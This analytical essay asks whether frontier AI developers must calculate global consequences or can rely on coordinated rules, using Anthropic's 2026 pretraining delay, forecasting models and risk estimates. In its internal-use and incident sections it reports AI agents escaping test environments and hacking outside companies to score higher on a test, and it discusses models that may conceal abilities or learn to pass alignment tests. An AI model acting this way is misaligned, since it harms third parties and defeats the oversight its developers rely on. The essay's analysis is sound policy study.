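# Must AI developers weigh the global consequences of their decisions, or are coordinated rules enough?

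## The question and the decisions it concerns

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its decisions affect people worldwide, including many who never use its products. There are two broad proposals for how it should take those people into account. The first is individual calculation, in which the company estimates the worldwide effects of each option, including how rivals, governments and users will react, and chooses on that basis. The second is to rely on coordinated rules, which several developers follow, by law or by agreement, on the understanding that the others will too.

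Anthropic made a decision of this kind in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The company delayed it mainly to improve the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it behaves as people intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers it learns, from theft. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

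Some of what the delay achieves, such as better security around the model weights, depends on Anthropic alone, but much of the rest depends on other companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the others carry on, the next level of capability may arrive at nearly the same date as it would have without the delay, from a company that took less care. A rival could also speed up to take advantage of the delay. If the others wait too, everyone gains six weeks.

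Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from his group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the wait. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Lifland expects this shorter wait to have a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout the coming period of rapid AI-driven progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

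### The decisions at issue

Training is the first of five kinds of decision that raise the problem, and internal use is another. Outsiders easily overlook internal use because a company can use a model for its own research before the public sees it. But internal use can also go wrong in ways that affect outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the episode among the disclosures that turned opinion inside the industry towards a slowdown.

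Releasing a model publicly lets anyone with access use its abilities, including attackers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had slowed the release because of this worry about the model's cyber capabilities. When a company publishes its methods, even a careless rival can use them, either to build more safely if the method is a good safeguard or to catch up if it is a cheaper way to train.

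Developers can delay any of these, and delay is itself a decision with its own effects. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Delay can also put a company behind its competitors. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its test environment, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company describes this competitive disadvantage as real.

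### Four terms

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. The July break-ins are an example, because OpenAI chose to run the test but Hugging Face and Modal Labs had intruders in their systems. Publishing a safeguard creates a positive externality.

In a collective action problem, each party does what makes sense for itself, but all of them end up with a result they like less than another they could have had. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, describes how this could happen in AI. It imagines a company with a very accurate image-recognition model that its engineers have not yet tested properly in real conditions. Fearing that a competitor will reach the market first, the company releases the model, betting that limited in-house testing is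 enough. If its competitors reason the same way, they all ship undertested systems, though each would have preferred to compete with safe ones. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

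The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens if someone takes it and what would have happened otherwise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's founding idea was that by building carefully and leading others to follow, the company could reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with a world in which Anthropic did not exist. This is a large counterfactual claim, and evidence that Anthropic's own models are safe cannot establish it. Amodei concedes that a company at the front also accelerates the field. Any estimate of Anthropic's effect on overall risk has to include that acceleration.

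A comment by Roger Dearnaley under StanislavKrym's post gives an example of such a calculation. Suppose a company believes that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if the company itself builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. Then the company should not stop alone. This reasoning is valid but leaves out the company's chance of finishing first and the effect of its participation on how much everyone hurries. Say the company has a one in three chance of finishing first. Staying in the race then raises the chance of a good outcome by about seven percentage points, a third of the gap. If one more competitor makes everyone hurry, and the hurry lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than seven points, the company should stop.

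Those missing quantities are part of the informational burden, meaning the facts and forecasts someone must have to apply a decision procedure correctly. Some procedures require much less information. In August 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra, then unreleased, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the published policy by which a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that policy had already committed the company to pausing development once a model reached that level. To apply it, OpenAI's staff had to find out what Astra could do, but they did not have to predict how Google would respond. Someone at OpenAI had already done part of the work by deciding where the threshold should be. The policy was not a coordinated rule, because it was OpenAI's own and gave no assurance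 about how anyone else would act.

### Three positions

Those who hold that developers must weigh global consequences point to the size of the stakes and how much depends on the developer. If the danger of a model depends on how carefully a company trains, tests and guards it, as Amodei insists, then the company is choosing how much danger to impose on everyone and ought to consider that when it decides. Rules also go out of date quickly in this field. A threshold written for last year's models may miss what this year's can do, and having met the requirement is a poor excuse for a developer that sees the harm coming. Anthropic appealed to global consequences in February 2026 when it withdrew an earlier commitment to pause, arguing that a pause by one developer alone could leave the world less safe.

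A company weighing the consequences of its own decisions may be biased by the large amount of money it has at stake. Lifland would let government block AI companies' releases and even their internal training runs. He expects many problems with that power but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities on the public's behalf.

The opposing view is that following good shared rules is enough, because nobody inside one company can trace the combined effects of many companies' decisions, and under good rules nobody there needs to. The political philosopher John Rawls made a similar general argument about individuals and institutions. OpenAI's 2019 paper illustrates the point with the European Union's restriction on lead in electronics, which required manufacturers to switch to lead-free solder to sell there. A firm that switched did not have to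 work out the worldwide effect of its own lead, and it had little to fear from competitors that kept the old solder, since they could not sell those goods in the EU.

Whether coordinated rules are enough depends largely on whether the rules are good. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and prove that their safeguards are adequate before each step up. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. But Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Until such rules are written, developers cannot meet their responsibilities by following them.

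On the intermediate position, a developer follows the shared rule wherever an adequate one exists. It estimates effects for itself where the rules don't cover a case, or under partial compliance, when some of those who should follow a rule do not. Amodei's proposals fit this position best. In his September essay he committed Anthropic to one step it could take alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He left common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and beyond that to agreement between governments. Because of legal obstacles, some of the coordination among companies is impossible without government help.

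Weighing global consequences only where the rules have gaps seems sensible, but it is hard to decide what counts as a gap. A developer that defines gaps narrowly will hardly ever weigh those consequences, while one that counts any imperfection in the rules as a gap will weigh them all the time and be tempted to find a gap whenever a rule becomes burdensome.

### Whether calculation is possible, wise or owed

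People debating these positions often conflate three questions: whether a developer can estimate the worldwide effects of its decisions at all, whether it decides better if it does, and whether it wrongs anyone if it doesn't.

If developers cannot calculate the full global consequences of their decisions, they have no duty to do so, but they may still have a duty to assess narrower risks. A company that cannot forecast its rivals' reactions for the next three years may still be able to tell whether a model would help a novice break into a hospital's network, and it may have a duty to find out. Showing that the full calculation is feasible would settle much less. A company that could produce a usable forecast for every training run might still do better with a fixed threshold, because forecasts made under commercial pressure tend to drift towards the answer that lets the work continue. Even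 if calculating in every case gave slightly better results, a developer would not automatically be obliged to do it. Perhaps nobody could fairly complain if it kept to a sound law that its competitors also kept.

Philosophers distinguish a standard of right action, which states what makes a decision right, from a decision procedure, which is the steps a person follows to make one. An airline pilot's pre-flight checklist is good because it makes flights safer, but the pilot does not estimate the probability of a crash at each line, and passengers would be worse off if she tried. Similarly, someone can believe that the right decision about a training run is whichever has the best effects for the world, and that developers will make that decision more often by obeying a threshold than by estimating effects. So even if global consequences are all that matters, it does not follow that a developer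 must calculate them.

Conversely, even if a developer's duty is simply to follow fair shared rules, those rules may require it to estimate consequences. Amodei wants legislation that makes companies complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. A company that obeyed such a law would be following a coordinated rule by estimating consequences. How much this weakens the contrast between rules and calculation depends on what the assessment has to cover. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a far smaller task than forecasting how the rest of the industry will respond to it.

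### Two senses of "suffice"

The claim that coordinated rules are enough could mean that they keep the risk low, or that a developer that follows them has done its duty. Either can be true without the other, and people who argue for or against rules seldom say which they mean.

Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. He disagrees, because he thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, an excellent American law that every American company obeyed would still not keep the risk low. But a company that obeyed it would not necessarily have done anything wrong, since the remaining danger might come entirely from developers the law does not reach.

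In the opposite case, the rules work well in general, but a developer that complies with them still falls short. Say the required tests catch nearly everything, but a company's engineers notice a serious flaw that the tests miss, and the company releases the model anyway. Amodei writes in his essay that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. On that view, the company in the example could have passed every required test and still owe damages to the people its model hurt.

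## What a developer would have to estimate

To decide by individual calculation, a developer has to estimate the counterfactual effect of its decision. The decision first affects people who use the model or suffer from its misuse, then has wider effects as rivals, governments and researchers respond. The developer has good data on the direct effects but very little on the later ones.

### The model and its substitutes

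Direct benefits and harms are the easiest to estimate, because the developer has test results, usage logs and incident reports. It can see that customers write software with a model, or that someone has tried to write malware with it, but usually not what happened next. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. OpenAI could trace what its agents had done, but each organisation had to find out what damage they had caused. Misuse that neither side noticed goes unrecorded. The effects of training a new model are even harder to estimate, because the model does not exist yet and the developer has to guess its abilities from those of its predecessor.

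The developer then has to subtract what would have happened anyway. If a model helps an attacker write a program that three free models would have written equally well, releasing the model does little extra harm. The same goes for benefits, since a programmer who switches to another assistant loses only the difference between the two. A developer can measure part of this by giving one group of volunteers the new model and another group only the tools already public. This test cannot include rivals' unreleased models, which may be on sale in two months. The rivals know what those models can do, but even they don't know what will be available in a year.

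### Rivals

Rivals can respond to a developer's decisions by changing their safeguards or their pace. Amodei expects good safeguards to spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Only those companies know whether they then changed anything. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also leads others to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A developer that counted the spread of its safeguards but not the racing would overestimate its good influence.

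*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. In the model, when one company slows to the pace that would be best for the three as a group, the others slow too, but only part of the way. Gan adds that this result depends on how the prize works, and that rivals will not necessarily slow down when one company does.

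To check this against real companies, a developer would need to know how its rivals divide their computing power, which each company knows only about itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose the division regularly and that an independent auditor verify it. Their example company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 4% for other research. This disclosure would show what rivals do after a delay, but not what they would have done without it, which they may not know themselves. OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails on the day Anthropic's delay became public, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, but a company can support common limits and keep training until they exist.

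China complicates the estimate further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, since the American models they distil (use to train their own) or steal would be weaker. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this effect into a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. The 81% follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it directly. In the same model, some domestic restrictions lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in the process and let the follower catch up when AI models are most dangerous.

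### Governments

When a company holds back voluntarily, legislators may require the same of everyone, or they may conclude that the industry is managing without a law. Amodei hopes for the first and presents Anthropic's recent steps as a demonstration of the legislation he wants. He also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, advocated measures similar to Anthropic's arrangement for outside evaluators. The accord came after his first essay, so he may have influenced it, but the officials who wrote it know better than he does what persuaded them. As Gan points out, the accord also sets no limit on speed and no penalties.

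Anthropic knows what it has told officials, and officials know their own plans and whatever their intelligence services have learned about foreign developers. But nobody knows how a legislature will vote on an unwritten bill.

### What the extra time is worth

Delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time well. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams advancing capabilities to safety-related projects. The company can count these people and the flaws they fix, but it cannot convert either count into a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

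In Gan's model the answer depends heavily on this missing number. The hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda = (h + k v)\,e^{-S}$$

where *h* is the danger of having models of the current ability in use, *v* is the speed at which ability is rising, *k* is the danger that each unit of that rise adds, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down gives *S* more time to grow before each new level of ability, which lowers the hazard there. It also means spending more months at each level, exposed to the danger *h*. With Gan's settings, one year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. If nobody learned anything about safety during the delay, the extra months would only add exposure, and the risk would go up.

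The 36% comes from a judgement about a hypothetical policy. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to make the model match a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which strict safety requirements reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The estimated benefit also depends on the starting probability. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers the probability by 24 percentage points if it starts at 75%, but by 11 points if it starts at 25%.

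### The long run

The developer also has to estimate how bad a catastrophe would be and how valuable a good outcome would be. To think about how quickly AI would change the world, Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests imagining that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. One then estimates how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect very capable AI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. A few weeks of preparation could be worth far more to someone who expects a fast transformation.

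No developer, rival or government has data on this, because it has never happened. The benefits are equally uncertain. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a delay that postpones the danger may also postpone some of the cures.

### The calculation as a formula

For a decision to delay, these estimates fit together as follows:

$$E[\Delta W] = E\Big[(1-s)(B-H) + V\big\{d\,p\,[\,q\,(a+(1-a)\,r) - c\,(1-r)\,] + g\big\}\Big]$$

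- *E* is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
- *ΔW* is the change in how well things go worldwide, compared with not delaying.
- *B* and *H* are the direct benefits and harms that the decision adds. For a delay both are usually negative, because users and attackers alike wait longer for the new model. Better safeguards make *H* more negative.
- *s* is the share of these effects that substitutes cancel, because people can use other models.
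- *V* is the value of avoiding a catastrophe, including everything that would follow in the long run.
- *d* is the length of the delay in days.
- *p* is the fraction of the delay by which the developer's own dangerous capabilities actually arrive later.
- *q* is how much each day of postponement lowers the probability of catastrophe if every developer shares it. It depends on how well they use the time.
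- *a* is the fraction of that reduction which the developer achieves on its own.
- *r* is how much of the postponement rivals copy. It is 1 if they copy all of it, 0 if they copy none, and negative if they speed up.
- *c* is how much each day of lost ground raises the probability of catastrophe, by making it likelier that a less careful rival gets there first.
- *g* is how much the response of governments lowers that probability.

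The developer can know *d* exactly and can estimate *B*, *H* and *s* from its own tests. Everything else depends on other people's decisions or on facts that nobody has established.

In the safety part of the formula, the gain from delay is the known length *d* multiplied by four uncertain quantities: *V*, *p*, *q* and the fraction of the industry that waits. Errors in these four therefore multiply. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, when all the errors point the same way. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error is about 3^√4, or a factor of nine. An estimate of 10 would then be compatible with anything from about 1 to 90.

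Subtraction causes a different problem, because a modest error in one estimate can turn a net benefit into a net harm. If the gain from waiting is 10 and the harm from losing ground to rivals is 8, the net benefit is 2. If that harm is actually a third larger, waiting does more harm than good.

The developer also cannot just multiply its best guesses together. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, a day of delay is worth 10 but rivals copy none of it, and in the other it is worth 2 and they copy all of it. Multiplying the average value, 6, by the average share copied, one half, gives 3 for the gain from rivals' copying. The true average is 1, because rivals copy only in the world where a day of delay is worth 2.

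### The model behind the six-week estimate

Anthropic's delay is a good test of the formula because Lifland has estimated one of the difficult quantities. The median estimate of two to three days, out of a 42-day delay, gives a *p* of roughly 5 to 7%.

The estimate comes from a forecasting model that the AI Futures Project described in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and has since updated. Its main inputs are computing power, human labour and the degree to which AI speeds up AI research. The model extrapolates the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, then adjusts for changes in those inputs. In the first stage, AI comes to do all of a project's coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.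 Faster coding can speed up overall progress only to a limited extent, because computing power for experiments is scarce. The forecasters run the model many times with different settings to get a range of dates.

The research that continues during the wait matters so much because, in most of the model's simulations, more than half of the progress comes from better software. Researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that his own proposal to cap how far developers take pretraining has the same weakness, because it would not account for advances made outside pretraining (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

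What a company stops doing therefore matters more than how long it stops. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found with the AI Futures Project's model that a 14-day wait like Anthropic's before each new model may assist with research would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay is longer than 14 days because the wait applies to every new model, and slower research in each round also delays the next model. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive AI progress by a year.

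All these figures depend on uncertain settings. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of these settings rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts 33 of them. Changing one could move the forecast date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The estimate for the delay need not be as sensitive to them, because it is the difference between two forecasts, with and without the delay, and an error that shifts both dates equally cancels out.

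An error about how much research AI is already doing would not cancel out as neatly. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the model still understates how much the newest systems contribute to research, going without a new system for six weeks probably delays progress by more than two or three days.

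Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If six weeks of preparation prevent one such setback, the delay may not slow Anthropic down at all, and *p* could be zero or even negative.

The true delay may also be shorter than 42 days. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Only Anthropic has the training schedule that would settle this.

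### When the answer changes

Suppose the delay does postpone Anthropic's dangerous capabilities by 2.5 days. Whether that makes the world safer depends mainly on how much rivals copy the delay and how well everyone uses the time. The table below varies both, using illustrative numbers. It leaves out the direct effects and governments' responses.

The value of well-used time comes from Gan's scenario, in which the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. In that scenario, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up) by 0.083, so 2.5 days lower it by about 0.0068. Multiplying 0.0068 by the 25% probability of escaping catastrophe gives a reduction of 0.0017 in the probability of catastrophe, or 17 chances in 10,000. The table rounds this to 18 and assumes three equally important companies, so Anthropic's own delay contributes 6 and its rivals contribute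 the other 12 if they copy the delay in full.

Suppose that losing 2.5 days reduces Anthropic's chance of finishing first by 0.2 percentage points, an invented figure. Suppose also, as in Roger Dearnaley's example, that a good outcome is 20 percentage points more likely if Anthropic finishes first. Losing ground then lowers the chance of a good outcome by 4 in 10,000 if rivals copy nothing, and this reduction shrinks to zero as they copy more.

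*Illustrative reduction in the probability of catastrophe, in chances per 10,000. Negative numbers mean that the delay increases the risk.*

| How well companies use the time | Rivals copy none of the delay | Rivals copy half | Rivals copy all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As well as in Gan's scenario | +2 | +10 | +18 |
| One third as well | −2 | +2 | +6 |
| They waste it | −4 | −2 | 0 |

If companies use the time well, the delay helps even when Anthropic waits alone, but it helps nine times as much when everyone waits. If they use it only a third as well, the delay does harm unless rivals copy at least a quarter of it. If rivals respond by speeding up half as much as Anthropic slows down, the delay does harm even when companies use the time well, with a result of −6.

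Changing *p* does not change any of these signs. If the delay postponed danger by five days instead of 2.5, every number in the table would double, because the time Anthropic gains and the ground it loses would both double. So Anthropic could use a better forecast of the postponement to judge how much the delay matters, but not whether it was a good idea.

The table also leaves out the security and alignment work that was Anthropic's main reason for waiting. Anthropic could have moved staff to this work without a delay, but it might then have had a more capable model before the protections for it were ready. The delay gives it six weeks to prepare for that model, even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. This benefit belongs in the first term of the formula, as a reduction in direct harm, and does not require rivals to copy anything. If it lowered the risk by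 even 3 chances in 10,000, a delay that Anthropic made alone and used only a third as well as in Gan's scenario would reduce the overall risk instead of increasing it.

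## How far the effects can be foreseen

Developers and forecasters have made enough dated judgements about AI's nearer effects for others to check how good they were. Nobody can check judgements about the most distant effects, and philosophers disagree about whether a decision-maker can say anything useful about those effects.

### A company's judgement of its own models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the catastrophic risks from its models. In the misalignment section, Anthropic makes eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low for the models it had in July.

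Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

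The review was fairly light and was based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The reviewers' grounds for agreeing affect how much their judgement can tell us about later models. A model that cannot do much damage is safe whatever it is inclined to do, but this is less reassuring as models become more capable. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. So even a correct judgement about the models of July 2026 is poor evidence about the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January.

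METR had already reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that AI could take over research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The case relied partly on a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On this evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, which Anthropic did not have when deciding whether to release it. This later evidence included the results of METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

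Much better access to company data did not remove the uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence could still plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR agreed in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

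A small difference in an estimate can matter when a company is that close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the assessment, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

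Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. If Anthropic is right, publishing the evidence would have helped others check its estimates but also sped up its rivals.

The effects are hard to foresee partly because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies report scores on alignment tests, but a model may have learned in training to do well on such tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk, even for a period of months.

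### Misjudgements in both directions

In February 2019, OpenAI made an early attempt to foresee the effects of a release when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to impersonate others and to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a small version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

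The nine quiet months may have meant that the fear was exaggerated, as critics concluded, but a staged release that worked or misuse that nobody detected would have looked the same. OpenAI could not observe what would have happened if it had published everything in February, so it never learned what difference waiting made.

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full-sized GPT-2, two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This showed OpenAI that others could produce a substitute, as it had expected. When it announced GPT-2, OpenAI had also said it was not sure its decision was right. In public, it mostly discussed how people might misuse the text the model generated. Arguably, GPT-2 affected the world more by helping to persuade researchers that larger models of the same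 design would keep getting better, and a nine-month delay was not going to change that.

In 2026 OpenAI erred the other way when it relied on a test environment that its agents escaped. It also misread the cause at first. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI initially understood the break-in at Hugging Face mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The two diagnoses lead to different forecasts, because engineers can close a hole in one test environment, but a model that resorts to such strategies when a task is hard may do so wherever someone gives it a hard task. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so outsiders had little chance to warn about it.

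The incident also disrupted OpenAI's own plans. On 18 August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), from the newsletter X-Risk Daily. A rival trying in June to predict OpenAI's pace for the autumn would have had no reason to expect this slowdown.

Anthropic had trouble finding out what its models had already done. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left the model connected to the internet. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that this search had missed. Anthropic discovered it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched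 roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also had to withdraw an explanation it gave Congress. It had said in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The letter is the subject of one of the complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

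In 2019 OpenAI may have overestimated the danger of a model that wrote passable prose, but in 2026 it underestimated the danger of a test, so raising every estimate of harm would not be a reliable correction. The recent cases do support spending more on investigation. Both companies learned most of what they now know by searching their own records, and they could have done so earlier without predicting anything about rivals or governments.

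### Forecasts of AI progress

Longer-term effects depend on how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project has published its predictions in enough detail for anyone to score them. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI starts doing AI research and progress accelerates sharply during 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

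In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario they had co-written with what had happened. They found in February 2026 that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions they could not express in numbers were on schedule. The mean was 75% when they weighted each prediction equally instead of each category. By July, fifteen months after the scenario was published, new data had raised their preliminary estimate of the overall pace to about 75% as well.

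Their predictions of future dates moved much more:

- In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The earlier date was only three months old.
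- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.
- In November, Lifland and colleagues made a much larger revision. It concerned a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. All the update's authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

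The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast in February. But METR's estimate has a wide range, and most of the evidence behind it is secret. The forecasters also get different dates from different methods. Their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating from what staff say about how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The forecasters also tried to find out why their earlier model had gone wrong, but reached no firm answer.

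Other forecasters have made errors of both kinds. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. On that view, AI might have been completing half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours by August. In fact, progress was roughly 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps. The length of task that AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically.

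*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found the opposite error in predictions that the Forecasting Research Institute had collected in 2022. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists had given 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on questions like this and their level of worry about the long run, so a developer cannot use the scores to decide whose view of the distant future to trust.

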